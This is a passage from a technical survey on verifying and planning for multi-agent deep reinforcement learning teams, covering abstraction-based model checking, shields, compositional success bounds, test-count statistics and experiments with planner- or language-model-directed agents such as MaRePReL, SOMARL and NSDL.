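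Riley and colleagues wrote their abstract model by hand. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) gives an algorithm that generates one from a detailed Markov game and proves which statements carry over between the two models. In its test, three agents collect flags and then head for a goal, and cameras can catch them along the way. The detailed game has about 820 million states, compared with 15,000 for a single agent.

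The algorithm starts by grouping states in which the same facts are true. It splits a group if one state allows a transition to other groups that another state cannot match with the same probabilities, even over several moves. In the corridor, all placements with A in the west room and B in the east room start in one group. The algorithm does not split this group just because B stands in the doorway in some states, since B can step aside before A crosses. But if a box traps B in the doorway in some states, A cannot cross, and the algorithm moves those states to a separate group.

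When no more splits are needed, the abstract game and the detailed game satisfy the same PCTL statements, as long as the statements do not count moves. For example, "both robots eventually cross with probability at least 0.9" carries over between the two games, but "both cross within 40 moves" does not.

El Mqirmi and colleagues generated 1,000 joint policies for the abstract game and checked them with Storm, another model checker. Only one policy met all the requirements. They computed the chance of capture assuming every camera had a direct view of the agents, and the chance of reaching the goal assuming the agents always passed outside the cameras' direct view.

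They then trained deep networks to carry out that abstract policy. During training, a shield blocked any action that departed from it, left the agent where it was, and gave it a penalty of 1. They switched the shield off for the final tests, which gave these results over five training runs:

| Outcome | Requirement | Computed from the model | Measured without the shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
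| Cameras catch agent 1 | below 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Cameras catch agent 2 | below 0.3 | 0.297 | 0.118 |
| Cameras catch agent 3 | below 0.3 | 0.176 | 0.052 |
| Agent 1 reaches the goal | at least 0.85 | 1 | 0.986 |
| Agent 2 reaches the goal | at least 0.8 | 0.884 | 0.873 |
| Agent 3 reaches the goal | at least 0.8 | 0.942 | 0.874 |
| All three reach the goal | at least 0.8 | 0.839 | 0.838 |

The learned policies met every requirement. Agent 3 fell furthest short of the model's prediction. It reached the goal in 87.4% of tests and was caught by the cameras in 5.2%. In the remaining 7% or so, it neither reached the goal nor was caught. El Mqirmi and colleagues suggest that the agents had too little practice at continuing after the cameras caught a teammate.

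Without the shield, agents learned almost equally good policies but entered an unsafe state in 61% of training episodes. "Unsafe" here means any state that violates the abstract policy, so the 61% is not a capture rate.

The proof has two limits. With the shield off, nothing forces the networks to follow the abstract policy, so the last column contains measurements, not guarantees. The shield is also looser than the abstract policy, because it lets agents finish their parts of a joint step at different times. Suppose one abstract step moves B out of the corridor and A into it. In the model, both moves happen simultaneously, but the shield may let A enter before B has left. The model checker could then compute a zero probability that both are in the corridor, even though the shield allows it. The requirements in the table avoid this problem because capture and reaching the goal are permanent.

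The detailed game is also a model. The theorem shows that abstraction adds no error, but not that a real camera has a 15% chance of catching a robot.

### Measuring one plan step at a time

The alternative is to test the networks themselves. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to combine tests of separate policies. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) added a full proof and extended the method to agents that observe only part of their surroundings. Both papers deal with a single agent rather than a team.

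Each low-level policy c has a set of entry states I, a set of exit states F and a time limit T. Its subtask specification requires that

P( reach F within T moves, starting from s ) ≥ p_c  for every s in I

Each policy's exit set must also lie entirely inside any other policy's entry set that it overlaps, so that the second policy can start wherever the first finishes.

The planner uses a small Markov decision process in which each action runs one policy. The policy succeeds with probability p_c and leads to the next abstract state; otherwise the whole task fails. By the composition theorem, if every policy meets its specification, the real probability of completing the task is at least the probability computed in this model.

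The proof multiplies the lower bounds on success along each route to the goal. The first policy succeeds with probability at least p₁. Any state where it finishes is an entry state for the second policy, which succeeds from there with probability at least p₂. Both therefore succeed with probability at least p₁p₂, and each further policy on the route multiplies this by its own bound. The steps need not be independent, because each bound p_c holds from every state in which its step can start.

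The designer sets only the overall target, such as 0.95, and an optimisation sets the success rates for the steps. It minimises the sum of all the p_c, subject to

Σ x(s, c) p_c ≥ 0.95

where the sum covers the policies whose exit is the goal, and x(s, c) is the expected number of times the plan runs policy c in abstract state s. Further constraints make these numbers consistent, so that the plan leaves each abstract state as often as it enters it. Policies that the plan does not need can have a required rate of zero, and the system does not train them.

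The system then trains the policy that is furthest below its required rate, tests it 300 times, and solves the optimisation again. A policy's required rate can't fall below the rate that policy has already achieved. Once a policy has used up its training budget, its required rate can't exceed its measured rate either.

Neary and colleagues tested this in a grid labyrinth with 12 policies, where touching lava ends the run and each action has a 10% chance of being replaced by another. The shortest route used four policies and ran through two lava rooms. To reach the target success rate of 0.95, the optimisation required rates of about 0.97 from two of these policies and nearly 1 from the others. The policy for the first lava room reached only 0.88 after 500,000 training steps, so that route could not meet the target. The planner switched to a longer route without lava, which used five policies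 with a required rate of 0.99 each, for a product of 0.951. The trained policies met the target. The planner made the same change of route when the agent had only camera-like images. In that version, the lava policy reached 0.94, and the predicted success rate for the route was 0.91.

In another test, Neary and colleagues arranged the same six rooms into four labyrinths. By the fourth, the system already had a tested policy for every room it needed. Before the agent had taken a step in that labyrinth, the system predicted that the target would be met.

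### Twenty steps and three robots

Success rates fall quickly over a long plan. If a robot's plan has 20 steps, each with a guaranteed success rate of 0.99, the guarantee for the whole plan is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Suppose three robots carry out such plans and all three must succeed. If their failures are independent, the team succeeds with probability 0.818³, or about 0.55. If their failures may be related in any way, the team's probability of success is only guaranteed to be at least 3 × 0.818 − 2, or about 0.45. Both figures assume that each robot's 0.99 still holds while the others are moving.

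The designer can recover the 0.55 without assuming independence by running the 60 steps one at a time. The team then acts as a single agent, and the composition theorem gives 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. But each step must now have a success rate of 0.99 from every combination of positions the three robots could be in when it starts, and two robots are always waiting while the third acts.

### How many tests a claim needs

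A measured success rate is uncertain because the number of tests is limited. Suppose a policy passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were above 1%, the chance of this would be below 0.99ⁿ. To claim a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the designer needs this chance to be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 tests without a failure, or 473 if the designer decides in advance to allow one failure. The claim covers one fixed policy and one fixed test distribution (the rule for choosing each test's starting conditions).

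The 300 tests per policy in the labyrinth are therefore barely enough to claim a success rate of 0.99, and only if the policy passes all of them. A policy that fails three times in 300 has a measured success rate of 0.99, but the 95% lower bound on its true rate is about 0.974. With five such policies in a row, the measured rates multiply to 0.951 and the lower bounds to 0.88. The 0.88 bound holds with less than 95% confidence, because any of the five bounds could be wrong.

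The algorithm also tests repeatedly during training and stops as soon as the predicted success rate passes the target. Lucky test results can end training too early, so a final claim needs a new set of tests. Neary and colleagues also ran the combined system, and its success rate closely matched the prediction.

Teams require many more tests. Suppose three robots take 60 steps in total, each with a different policy, and the designer wants to guarantee a team success rate of 0.9 without assuming independence. Each robot then needs a success rate of 0.967, and each step needs 0.9983. To establish all 60 step success rates together with 95% confidence, every policy has to pass about 4,200 tests without a failure, or about 250,000 tests across all policies.

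Testing the complete team takes far fewer runs. If the team completes 29 runs without a failure, the designer can claim a success rate of at least 0.9 with 95% confidence. But this claim applies only to the plan and the distribution of starting positions tested, whereas tests of individual steps can be reused for any plan built from those steps, as in the fourth labyrinth.

### Every possible entry state

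The composition theorem uses a policy's lowest success rate over all its entry states, but Neary and colleagues measured an average over randomly chosen ones. Suppose a policy always succeeds from nine of its ten entry states and half the time from the tenth. Its average is 0.95, but if the preceding policy always finishes in the tenth state, it will succeed only half the time. More tests of the same kind would estimate the average more precisely but would not reveal the lower rate.

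A designer can test each entry state separately when there are only a few. In a continuous version of the labyrinth, an agent rolled a ball between circular areas half a metre in radius. The ball could arrive at any speed up to half a metre per second, so there were infinitely many entry states. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling gives only a rough estimate of the lowest success rate across these states, although it was good enough for planning in their tests.

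In the corridor example, the preconditions of "A crosses" let B stand in any of the east room's four cells, including the doorway. Suppose B stays where it is while A crosses. A test that places B at random gives A a success rate of about 0.75, but the rate is zero when B starts in the doorway. The designer can add "B away from the doorway" to the preconditions. The plan then needs an earlier step that moves B out of the way, and the success rate of that step must also be tested.

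### Measuring the error of a learned model

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (AAMAS 2025) combine the two approaches in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*. They learn an abstract model from simulation, compute the probability of success in that model, and measure how far the model departs from the simulated environment. Their method controls only one agent, and the other moving characters are adversaries with random behaviour.

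The designer supplies a map of connected rooms. For each direction, the agent learns a policy for leaving a room in that direction while avoiding danger, and a simplified model with a finite number of abstract states. The policy uses only the abstract state, so the software can calculate exactly how well the policy performs in the model. A planner then chooses a direction each time the agent enters a room. The best choice can depend on which door the agent came in by, so the planner has to record the door.

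The measure of model error, L, compares two probability distributions over the next abstract state, one from the simulator and one from the learned model. It is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities, averaged over the states the policy visits. If V is the policy's value in the simulator and V̄ its value in the model, then from the starting states

| V − V̄ | ≤ L × N / (1 − γ)

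where N is the average episode length and γ the discount factor. The value is a discounted success probability, in which success after n moves counts as γⁿ instead of 1.

Delgrange and colleagues cannot compute L exactly, so they estimate it from simulated moves. This gives a probably approximately correct (PAC) bound, meaning that the estimate plus a small margin ε exceeds the true error with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, their formula requires 14,979 simulated moves. A similar bound applies to the value difference.

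Another theorem extends the guarantee from single rooms to the whole map. Training may start the agent anywhere in a room, but the planner always brings it in through a door, so a model that is accurate on average over the training states may be inaccurate near the door. The theorem therefore adds a term for errors in the modelled entry positions and assumes that training can reach every state the agent visits under the planner.

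In the experiments, the estimates of L were between 0.48 and 0.78 in a grid world and between 0.32 and 0.48 in the video game Doom. With γ = 0.99, even the lowest estimate gives a bound of 32 × N. Values lie between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 does not constrain them. L would have to be 0.000005 to give a bound of 0.05 with episodes of 100 moves.

Part of the problem is that the error is estimated as 1 minus the average probability that the model gave to the state that actually came next. This estimate cannot approach zero while the next abstract state remains uncertain, however good the model is. For example, if two next states are equally likely, a model that is exactly right gives each a probability of 0.5, so the estimated error is 0.5 although the true error is zero. The high figures may therefore partly reflect the adversaries' random movements.

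The measured results are more informative than the bounds. Delgrange and colleagues trained four policies per game, one for each direction, and reused them as they added rooms and adversaries:

| Test | Success rate | Value predicted by the model | Measured value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doom, 8 adversaries | 0.893 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 14 adversaries | 0.780 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 20 adversaries | 0.393 | 0.087 | 0.069 |
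| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 0.547 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 0.700 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 3 lives | 0.493 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 0.567 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

In Doom, the predictions were close to the measured values. In most of the grid-world tests, the model's predictions of the discounted value were far too high, and in the nine-room test with three lives, the prediction was 43 times too high. Delgrange and colleagues also describe the grid-world predictions as consistent with the results, because the predictions lie between the measured discounted value and the success rate, but the model predicts the discounted value, not the success rate.

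### Retraining a teammate

For a robot in a team, the environment includes its teammates. If B follows a fixed policy π_B, the probability that A's action a leads from state s to state s′ is

p_A(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_B(b | s) p(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum is over B's possible actions b. Every test of A is a test under these probabilities. Retraining B changes π_B and therefore changes p_A, even though nobody has altered A's network or the building.

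Suppose A passed 299 crossing tests while B waited in the far corner of its room. Engineers then retrain B to finish sooner, and it learns to wait in the doorway. A's success rate falls from at least 0.99 to zero. The earlier tests were sound, but only for B's old policy. The error bounds of Delgrange and colleagues would also no longer apply if one of the moving characters were a learning teammate, because a change in its policy would change the transitions that the model was trained to predict.

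Retraining the policy for an earlier step is less of a problem when only one agent acts. If the next policy has a guaranteed success rate from every entry state, that guarantee still holds whichever entry state the retrained policy finishes in. An average success rate may no longer be accurate, because the retrained policy may finish more often in the difficult states.

A contract can limit the damage from retraining B. If it requires B to stay out of the doorway until A has crossed, retraining cannot teach B to wait there. But A's success rate must then hold for everything the contract still allows B to do, and tests with one version of B do not establish that.

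Some probabilities from a verified model still apply after retraining. In the game with cameras, the computed limit of 0.297 on agent 2's chance of capture assumes direct views throughout, so it would still apply to retrained networks if the shield stayed on and the camera figures were right. The computed chances of reaching the goal would no longer apply, because a shield does not enforce progress.

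## Experiments with planners directing deep multi-agent learners

Calculating the bounds on team success requires figures from policies that have run together, and for deep networks these must come from experiments. In the studies below, a symbolic planner or a substitute for one directs several agents at once. Most of the studies measured how often the team completed its task and how much training it needed. A team can complete its task without following the plan, so these results are weaker evidence of adherence than of performance.

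### How MaRePReL assigns and checks plan steps

Prabhakar and colleagues built MaRePReL by extending the single-agent system RePReL to teams. At the start of each episode, an HTN planner called SHOP turns the goals into one ordered list of steps. For two taxi passengers, the list could be "pick up 1, drop 1, pick up 2, drop 2". A task distributor then splits the list among the agents. It gives steps joined by a causal link to the same agent, so the taxi that picks up passenger 1 also drops that passenger. The distributor evens out the load by treating every step as the same amount of work, so it doesn't consider which taxi is closer.

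Each kind of plan step has its own deep Q-network. Both taxis use the same network for pickups, and it trains on pickup moves from both. As in RePReL, each network receives only the facts relevant to its step. The software selects these facts using hand-written rules about which facts influence which others one move later. During a pickup, the network receives the positions of both taxis, the passenger's location, and which taxi the passenger is in, if any. The other taxi's position is included because a crash changes the reward. The network does not receive the other taxi's plan step, so it has no direct information about where that taxi is going.

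An agent earns an extra reward for finishing a step, and then starts its next one. After every move, the program checks that the preconditions of each agent's step still hold and that its effects are not already true. If either check fails, the planner makes a new plan from the current state. In the office world, for example, an agent collects an item by walking over it. If agent 2 walks over the coffee that agent 1 was supposed to fetch, agent 1 no longer needs to fetch it, and the planner can assign the delivery to agent 2.

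This check detects changes in the facts but would not detect a lack of progress. If B stands in the doorway while A tries to leave the corridor, no fact in the plan changes, so the planner would keep the same plan until the episode ran out of time. Because the program repeats the check on every move, preconditions must also stay true throughout a step, as in Ryan's system. The corridor plan would therefore need "no other robot in corridor" instead of "no robot in corridor".

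The corridor plan has a more basic problem in MaRePReL, because B can cross only when A is in the east room, and A gets there by crossing. This causal link means the distributor would have to give both crossings to the same robot. HATP, by contrast, can place linked steps in separate streams and make one agent wait for another. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are only loosely coupled and work in parallel on separate parts of the task. They suggest adding a partial-order planner and "wait" steps for tasks that need closer coordination.

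### Taxis, offices and dungeons

The experiments used three grid worlds with three tasks each:

| World | Agents | Tasks | Penalty when agents collide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi | 2 | transport two, three or four passengers | 100, and the episode ends |
| Office | 2 | visit four places; collect mail and coffee; deliver both | 30 |
| Dungeon | 3 | defeat a skeleton, a dragon or both, then escape | none |

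Prabhakar and colleagues ran five trials of 3 million steps for each method. They compared MaRePReL with deep Q-networks that learn independently, deep Q-networks that share their weights, and QMIX, which combines the agents' value estimates into one estimate for the team during training. A fourth baseline gave Q-networks a numerical summary of the plan. QMIX could not run in the dungeon because it needs a fixed number of agents, and agents there can die.

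In the taxi world, MaRePReL learned all three tasks, while every baseline still had a success rate near zero after 3 million steps. Some baselines did better in the other worlds. The networks with shared weights learned the first two office tasks optimally, which Prabhakar and colleagues attribute to the goals always being in the same places. They also learned to defeat the skeleton, but took about a million steps, longer than MaRePReL. No baseline learned to deliver the mail and coffee or to defeat the dragon.

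MaRePReL could also reuse trained networks on new tasks. Networks trained with two passengers were trained further with four, and in under half a million additional steps they reached the success rate that had taken 3 million steps from scratch. The reduction in training is smaller if the steps with two passengers are counted. The result still fits the design, because the network's input for a pickup does not depend on how many other passengers are waiting, so two more passengers make the plan longer without adding a new kind of step to learn. Networks trained to visit four places in the office also adapted to collecting mail and coffee, with almost 100% success, while the baselines did poorly or failed.

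### Giving a network the plan as an input

The baseline most relevant to the role of planning received plans from the same HTN planner that MaRePReL uses. The language model BERT converted each agent's part of the plan into numbers, which the software averaged and reduced to four. The agent's Q-network received these four numbers along with its usual observations. This baseline could not learn any of the taxi tasks.

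So giving a network the plan only as an input was not enough. Such a network has to learn that the numbers are useful and how they relate to its moves. In MaRePReL, the plan determines which network acts, what that network observes and when it receives an extra reward.

The baseline may have failed because four averaged numbers describe a plan poorly. "Pick up passenger 1" and "pick up passenger 2" differ by one character, and averaging can lose the order of the steps. A fairer test would give the network a simple code for its current step and passenger. The baseline also lacks several features of MaRePReL, including separate networks and a reduced state, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of each. Giving a single network both the current step and the reduced state would help separate these effects.

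### Crashes in the taxi world

MaRePReL penalises collisions but does not prevent them. It has nothing like a central shield, which would check the taxis' joint action before they move. Each pickup or drop earns a reward of 20, so transporting two passengers earns 80, less than the penalty of 100 for one crash. Training therefore strongly favours avoiding crashes.

Prabhakar and colleagues report success rates without counting collisions. In the taxi world, a crash ends the episode, so a 95% success rate would mean that at most 5% of episodes ended in a crash. The success rate gives no such limit in the office, where two agents can bump into each other, lose 30 each and still deliver the mail, which counts as a success.

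MaRePReL has two other limits that would matter outside a grid world. It assumes that the agents can observe the whole state, and its planner's search space grows exponentially with the number of agents and kinds of step.

### A planner that steers agents away from traps

*Hierarchical Task Network Planning for Facilitating Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) describes SOMARL, which uses mainly reward to make agents follow the plan. It was designed for tasks where the environment gives a small reward for giving up early. In the FindTreasure test, two agents start in a lower room. One has to stand at a lever so that the other can go through a passage to the treasure, which earns each of them 100. If one agent is at the lever and the other steps on a trap, the episode ends and each earns 3. The trap is easier to find, so agents that learn from these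 rewards may settle for the trap.

The designer first draws a tree of subgoals that leads from the starting state to the goal. Each subgoal appears once for every way of assigning the agents to its roles, such as agent 1 at the lever and agent 2 in the passage, or the reverse. An HTN planner picks a path through the tree. A component called the meta-controller then activates the learned policy for each step on the path in turn. These policies train with MAPPO on the reward

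r = r_env + 5 − 0.01n, if the agents have reached the step's subgoal

r = 0, otherwise

where r_env is the environment's reward for that move and n is 1 if that reward is negative and 0 if not. Since the trap is not a subgoal, its reward never reaches the policies. Unlike a potential-based bonus, this reward deliberately changes which behaviour pays, so SOMARL's results depend on the designer having chosen the right subgoals.

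The planner also uses the policies' results. It lowers its estimate of a step's cost by the total reward that the step's policy has earned so far, so it increasingly chooses steps that the agents can complete. With rewards like those in the two tests, this total never decreases. The estimated cost of a route that works early will therefore keep falling, and the planner may stay with that route even if a better one exists. That would do little harm in FindTreasure, where either agent can take the lever.

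Mu and colleagues report that SOMARL had the steadiest learning curve and the highest reward at the end of training in FindTreasure, although one baseline, G2ANet, did well at times. SOMARL's lead was larger in MoveBox, where two agents carry a box together. Moving it to the target area earns each agent 100, and moving it into a trap on the way earns each 10 and ends the episode. Only SOMARL reached the target consistently in all four layouts. In the hardest layout, a key worth 5 lies just in front of the trap, and every baseline learned to take the key and then move the box into the trap, for a total of 15.

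One of those baselines, h-MAPPO, had the same subgoals and the same lower-level training but used a neural network to choose among the subgoals. This makes it a better test of the planner than the plan-embedding baseline in MaRePReL, which differed in several ways at once. When Mu and colleagues removed SOMARL's added reward in FindTreasure, performance dropped considerably, so the planner's choice of steps did not account for the whole benefit.

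Both tests had only two agents. The move that triggers the trap remains available throughout, and no component blocks it. Success rates measure how often the team reached the goal but do not separate runs that ended in the trap from runs that ran out of time.

### A language model in the planner's place

MaRePReL and SOMARL both need a person to write a planning model. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026) used a language model instead. They built a video game in which two teams of two fight over a zone, and a team wins by holding it for eight seconds in total. When a player dies, their team loses half its progress. The language model, Gemma 3 27B, receives a short description of the game about twice a second and assigns each of its two players one of four skills: navigate, combat, secure or retreat. A separate deep network for each skill controls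 movement and shooting.

They compared this team with two others. One used the same four skills, chosen by a behaviour tree, which is a set of hand-written rules checked in order of priority. The other had no separate skills. Each of its players ran a copy of a single network that had learned the whole game. Each pair of teams played 1,000 matches:

| Match | First team won | Second team won | Draws |
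| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour tree against single network | 72.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% |
| Language model against single network | 67.0% | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Behaviour tree against language model | 51.5% | 46.4% | 2.1% |

Hösch and colleagues call the behaviour tree and the language model statistically equivalent because the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.103). That claim is too strong, because a non-significant difference means only that the data do not rule out equality, while showing equivalence requires ruling out every difference large enough to matter. The behaviour tree won 515 of the 979 matches that had a winner. The 95% confidence interval for its true share runs from about 49% to 56%, so it could well be the better team by a noticeable margin.

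The single network won least often, even though its players were the best fighters. They killed about two opponents for every death, compared with 0.9 for the language model's team and 0.4 for the behaviour tree's. The network's reward may partly explain this, since it gave 3 for a kill and only 10 for a win. Measurements of individual members can therefore be misleading about how well a team performs.

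The language model's main advantage was against human teams. Its team won 25.6% of these matches, compared with 13.3% for the behaviour tree and 1.1% for the single network. Nine of the 15 participants picked it as the most like competent human players, although its average score for this was 2.8 out of 5, slightly below neutral. Several participants noticed that the behaviour tree's players always went for health at the same point. The language model switched between skills in more varied ways. This makes its team a better opponent in a game but also harder to predict, which would be a disadvantage in a warehouse.

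The method saves less development effort than it first appears to. Hösch and colleagues say that it avoids manual rule engineering, but their prompt contains rules for using each skill. One rule is that the model should choose "retreat" only when a player is badly hurt, is outside the zone and has a health pickup available, which is a precondition written in English. Another is that one player should guard the area while the other holds the zone. Writing such rules is easier than writing a formal model, but someone still has to know the right tactics.

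A symbolic planner could not choose a step whose preconditions were false in its model, but the language model can. It is also prompted to reply instantly without reasoning, and it returns only two skill numbers, so there is no sequence of steps whose effects anyone could check in advance. A designer could recover some of the lost assurance by having ordinary software reject skills whose preconditions do not hold, but this would not show that the chosen skills lead to the goal.

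Switching skills twice a second also undermines the kind of guarantee Neary and colleagues gave for policies run in sequence, because a new skill can take over before the old one finishes. Hösch and colleagues suggest that the language model sometimes switched too early, and that after a switch the networks sometimes faced situations unlike those in their training. They tested only one language model, which is small by 2026 standards. A stronger one might choose better, but it would still need to answer within half a second.

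Language models can also reduce the amount of training needed. *L2M2* (Geng et al., 2025) uses one to set navigation goals for a learning team, and reports better performance than its baselines in the VMAS simulator with less than 20% of the training samples.

### Language models and formal plans for robots

A language model can also write the plan itself from a formal planning model. Rasanji, Wei-Kocsis and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Toward Deployable Multi-Robot Collaboration via a Symbolically-Guided Decision Transformer*, using two simulated robots that make sandwiches or pack groceries together. They describe each task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the usual input format for symbolic planners, but give the description to the language model LLaMA 3. Software turns each step of LLaMA 3's plan, such as "PICK Chad ham", into target coordinates for the robots' arms.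 A decision transformer, a network trained on recorded runs to predict the next action, then moves the arms towards those coordinates.

LLaMA 3 produced correct plans for all the sandwich tasks and 90% of the grocery tasks. It was allowed up to five further attempts when a plan broke a constraint, and a person could add advice in plain language. In the printed example, the plan does not match the PDDL file. The PDDL goal puts cucumber directly on the first slice of bread, but the plan puts a beef patty there, as the example's recipe requires. The file also calls one robot David, while the plan calls it Dave. These may be editing slips, but a sound symbolic planner given that file could not have returned that plan, because the plan does not reach the stated goal and uses a robot the file does not define.

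The learned network did much better with the plan's subgoals as an input. The robots reached 95.3% of subgoals for five-item sandwiches and 80.7% for eight-item ones, compared with 43.1% and 29.6% without that input. A subgoal counted as reached if the arms came close enough to it. The figures therefore measure adherence to the plan, which these studies rarely report. Rasanji and colleagues call them task success rates, but they do not measure how many sandwiches the robots finished. Robots that missed three of the 16 steps in every eight-item sandwich would score 81% without completing one.

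After the network chooses an action, a rule-based checker corrects it if it breaks a physical constraint such as collision avoidance. This resembles a shield placed after the learner. Rasanji and colleagues do not report how often the checker corrected an action, so the results do not show how safe the network's actions were before correction.

*NSDL* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides planning between a learned vision-language model and a deterministic solver. The model takes a picture of the scene and an instruction, and writes a sketch of the plan that lists the unmet goals and the main steps in order, with a robot for each step. The solver then fills in the rest. If the sketch puts an item into a closed cabinet, the solver adds a step to open it. If one robot picks up an apple and another has to put it down, the solver adds a handover. It then breaks the steps into basic actions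 and schedules them so that no robot does two things at once or holds more objects than it has hands for. If it cannot do so, it returns the reason, and the model revises the sketch.

The solver guarantees only that an accepted plan can be carried out in the state the sketch assumes, given the solver's model of the actions. It does not receive the image, so it cannot check whether that state is the real one. If a plate is already on the table but the vision-language model lists it as still to be moved, the solver will schedule a valid but unnecessary trip. This is the labelling problem again, with the vision-language model acting as the labelling function. The solver also does less than a full planner. It receives neither the initial state nor the goal, and it never adds a main step that the vision-language model omitted.

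The version with 7 billion parameters produced successful plans for 97.0% of cases outside its training distribution on the public benchmark VIKI-L2. A plan counted as successful if it worked from the true starting state, reached the goal and was no longer than a reference plan. Errors of order and timing almost disappeared with the solver in place, and returned when Tan and colleagues trained the model without it. The remaining failures came from misjudging the scene. In most of these, the model omitted a required goal, and giving it correct information about the scene did not reduce the number of omissions.

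These scores come from replaying the plans symbolically, with actions such as "grasp" and "place" as single steps that work whenever their preconditions hold. The 97.0% is therefore the success rate of the plans themselves, and a team of learned policies carrying them out would succeed less often.

### A learned scheduler in a welding cell

In *Multi-Robot Motion and Task Planning in Automotive Production* (Wete, Greenyer and colleagues, 2024), four welding robots share 12 tasks on the underside of a car. Conventional trajectory planning handles the robots' movements and the learner decides which robot does which task next, which reverses the usual arrangement. A formal model written for PRISM limits the learner's choices by excluding assignments that could cause a collision, give one task to two robots, or start a task before the tasks it depends on are complete. The software finds possible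 collisions by simulating every pair of movements by different robots.

The learner uses a Q-table instead of a deep network, and its reward is the negative of the time that passes. Wete and colleagues compared it with random choice and with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates possible futures before each decision. All three could choose only from the assignments that the model allowed. Over 2,000 cars, they took these average times per car:

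| Method | No interruptions | Random interruptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 19.04 s | 29.29 s |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 18.87 s | 28.58 s |
| Q-learning | 18.80 s | 28.26 s |

Q-learning saved 1.3% without interruptions and 3.5% with them. These small savings suggest that the formal model already excludes most bad schedules, so even random choices give reasonable ones.

Wete and colleagues found no violations of the safety requirements, including when choices were random. Like the zero collision counts for shields, this result mainly confirms that the software works. The 2,000 cycles ran on the same PRISM model that supplies the allowed assignments, so they did not test whether the model matches a real cell, where a cable might hang in a robot's path.

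To handle larger cells, they sample random runs of the model instead of synthesising a complete controller. For each configuration, with up to ten robots and 40 tasks, 113 runs supported the claim that a cycle finishes with probability at least 0.98. The number of runs was the same for every configuration, as it should be under their sequential test if no run fails. By the simpler calculation for tests without a failure, 113 runs are enough to claim 0.96 with 99% confidence, since 0.96¹¹³ ≈ 0.01, but 0.98 with only about 90% confidence. A central shield would give a stronger result, but it quickly becomes too large to compute as the team grows.

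### What the studies counted

The main studies differ in what the plan does and in whether they recorded departures from it:

| System | Agents | Role of the plan | Outcome measured | Adherence or violations reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MaRePReL | 2 or 3 | assigns steps, selects networks and reduces their inputs | task success | no |
| SOMARL | 2 | selects policies and sets their reward | reward and task success | no |
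| King of the Hill | 2 per team | none; a language model selects skills | wins, combat figures and human ratings | skill choices by situation; no count of broken rules |
| Symbolically guided decision transformer | 2 | supplies target positions | correct plans and subgoals reached | share of subgoals reached; no count of corrected actions |
| NSDL | teams from a set of six robots | is itself the output | plan success in symbolic replay | causes of plan failure; no learned movement |
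| Welding cell | 4 | a formal model limits task assignments | time per car | no safety violations found in 2,000 cycles |

The welding cell is the only system in the table with a reported count of safety violations, and it uses no deep network. NSDL includes a detailed account of what goes wrong in a plan, but no learned policy executes the plan. Where deep networks control a team's movements, the closest measure is the share of subgoals reached in the sandwich tests.

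The missing counts would be easy to collect. MaRePReL's program already flags every move that invalidates a plan, the taxi world registers every crash to end the episode, and SOMARL's environments register every trap. Reporting these events per thousand episodes would show whether two teams with the same success rate differ in how often they leave the plan.

None of the results above comes from a physical robot. MaRePReL and SOMARL ran in grid worlds, the King of the Hill teams in a game engine, and the sandwich-making robots in a simulator. Wete and colleagues designed their software to connect to the control interface of ABB industrial robots, but they leave tests on real cells to future work. Such tests would compare the movement times and collision checks in their model with measurements. For learned policies, they would also show how often the sensors wrongly register a plan step as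 finished.

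## How guarantees weaken when deep networks carry out a loose plan

The success rates of planner-directed teams don't show why runs failed. Planning theory and experiments, mostly with a single robot, explain more about how a valid plan can lead to bad behaviour and which repairs help.

### When an abstract plan has a concrete version

In *The Downward Refinement Property*, Bacchus and Yang (1991) studied planners that solve a simplified problem first and then fill in the details. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever the detailed problem has a solution, the planner can refine every abstract solution into a detailed one. The planner then never has to go back and pick a different abstract plan.

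In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, the same authors call this a strong requirement that hierarchies often fail to meet in practice. They model such hierarchies by giving each abstract plan a probability p of being refinable. If each plan's chance is independent of the others, a planner must try about 1/p abstract plans, or ten when p is 0.1. In tests with two planners, abstraction sped up the search only when most abstract plans were refinable, and otherwise sometimes slowed it down.

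Their analysis also shows why planning for teams is difficult. To refine a plan, the planner fills the gap before each abstract step with concrete actions. If a gap needs k actions and there are b choices for each, the planner searches about bᵏ sequences. But if r gaps affect each other, it has to solve them together, which means searching about bʳᵏ sequences. With five choices for each action and six actions per gap, two independent gaps require 2 × 5⁶ = 31,250 sequences, and two interacting gaps require 5¹², or about 244 million. Training robots separately ignores the same interaction, although a learned policy doesn't list sequences as the planner does.

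Marthi, Russell and Wolfe proposed a more flexible description of a plan step, called angelic semantics. Let R(h, s) be the set of states that some way of carrying out step h can reach from state s. This set is usually too large to write down, so the planner uses a lower and an upper approximation:

L(h, s) ⊆ R(h, s) ⊆ U(h, s)

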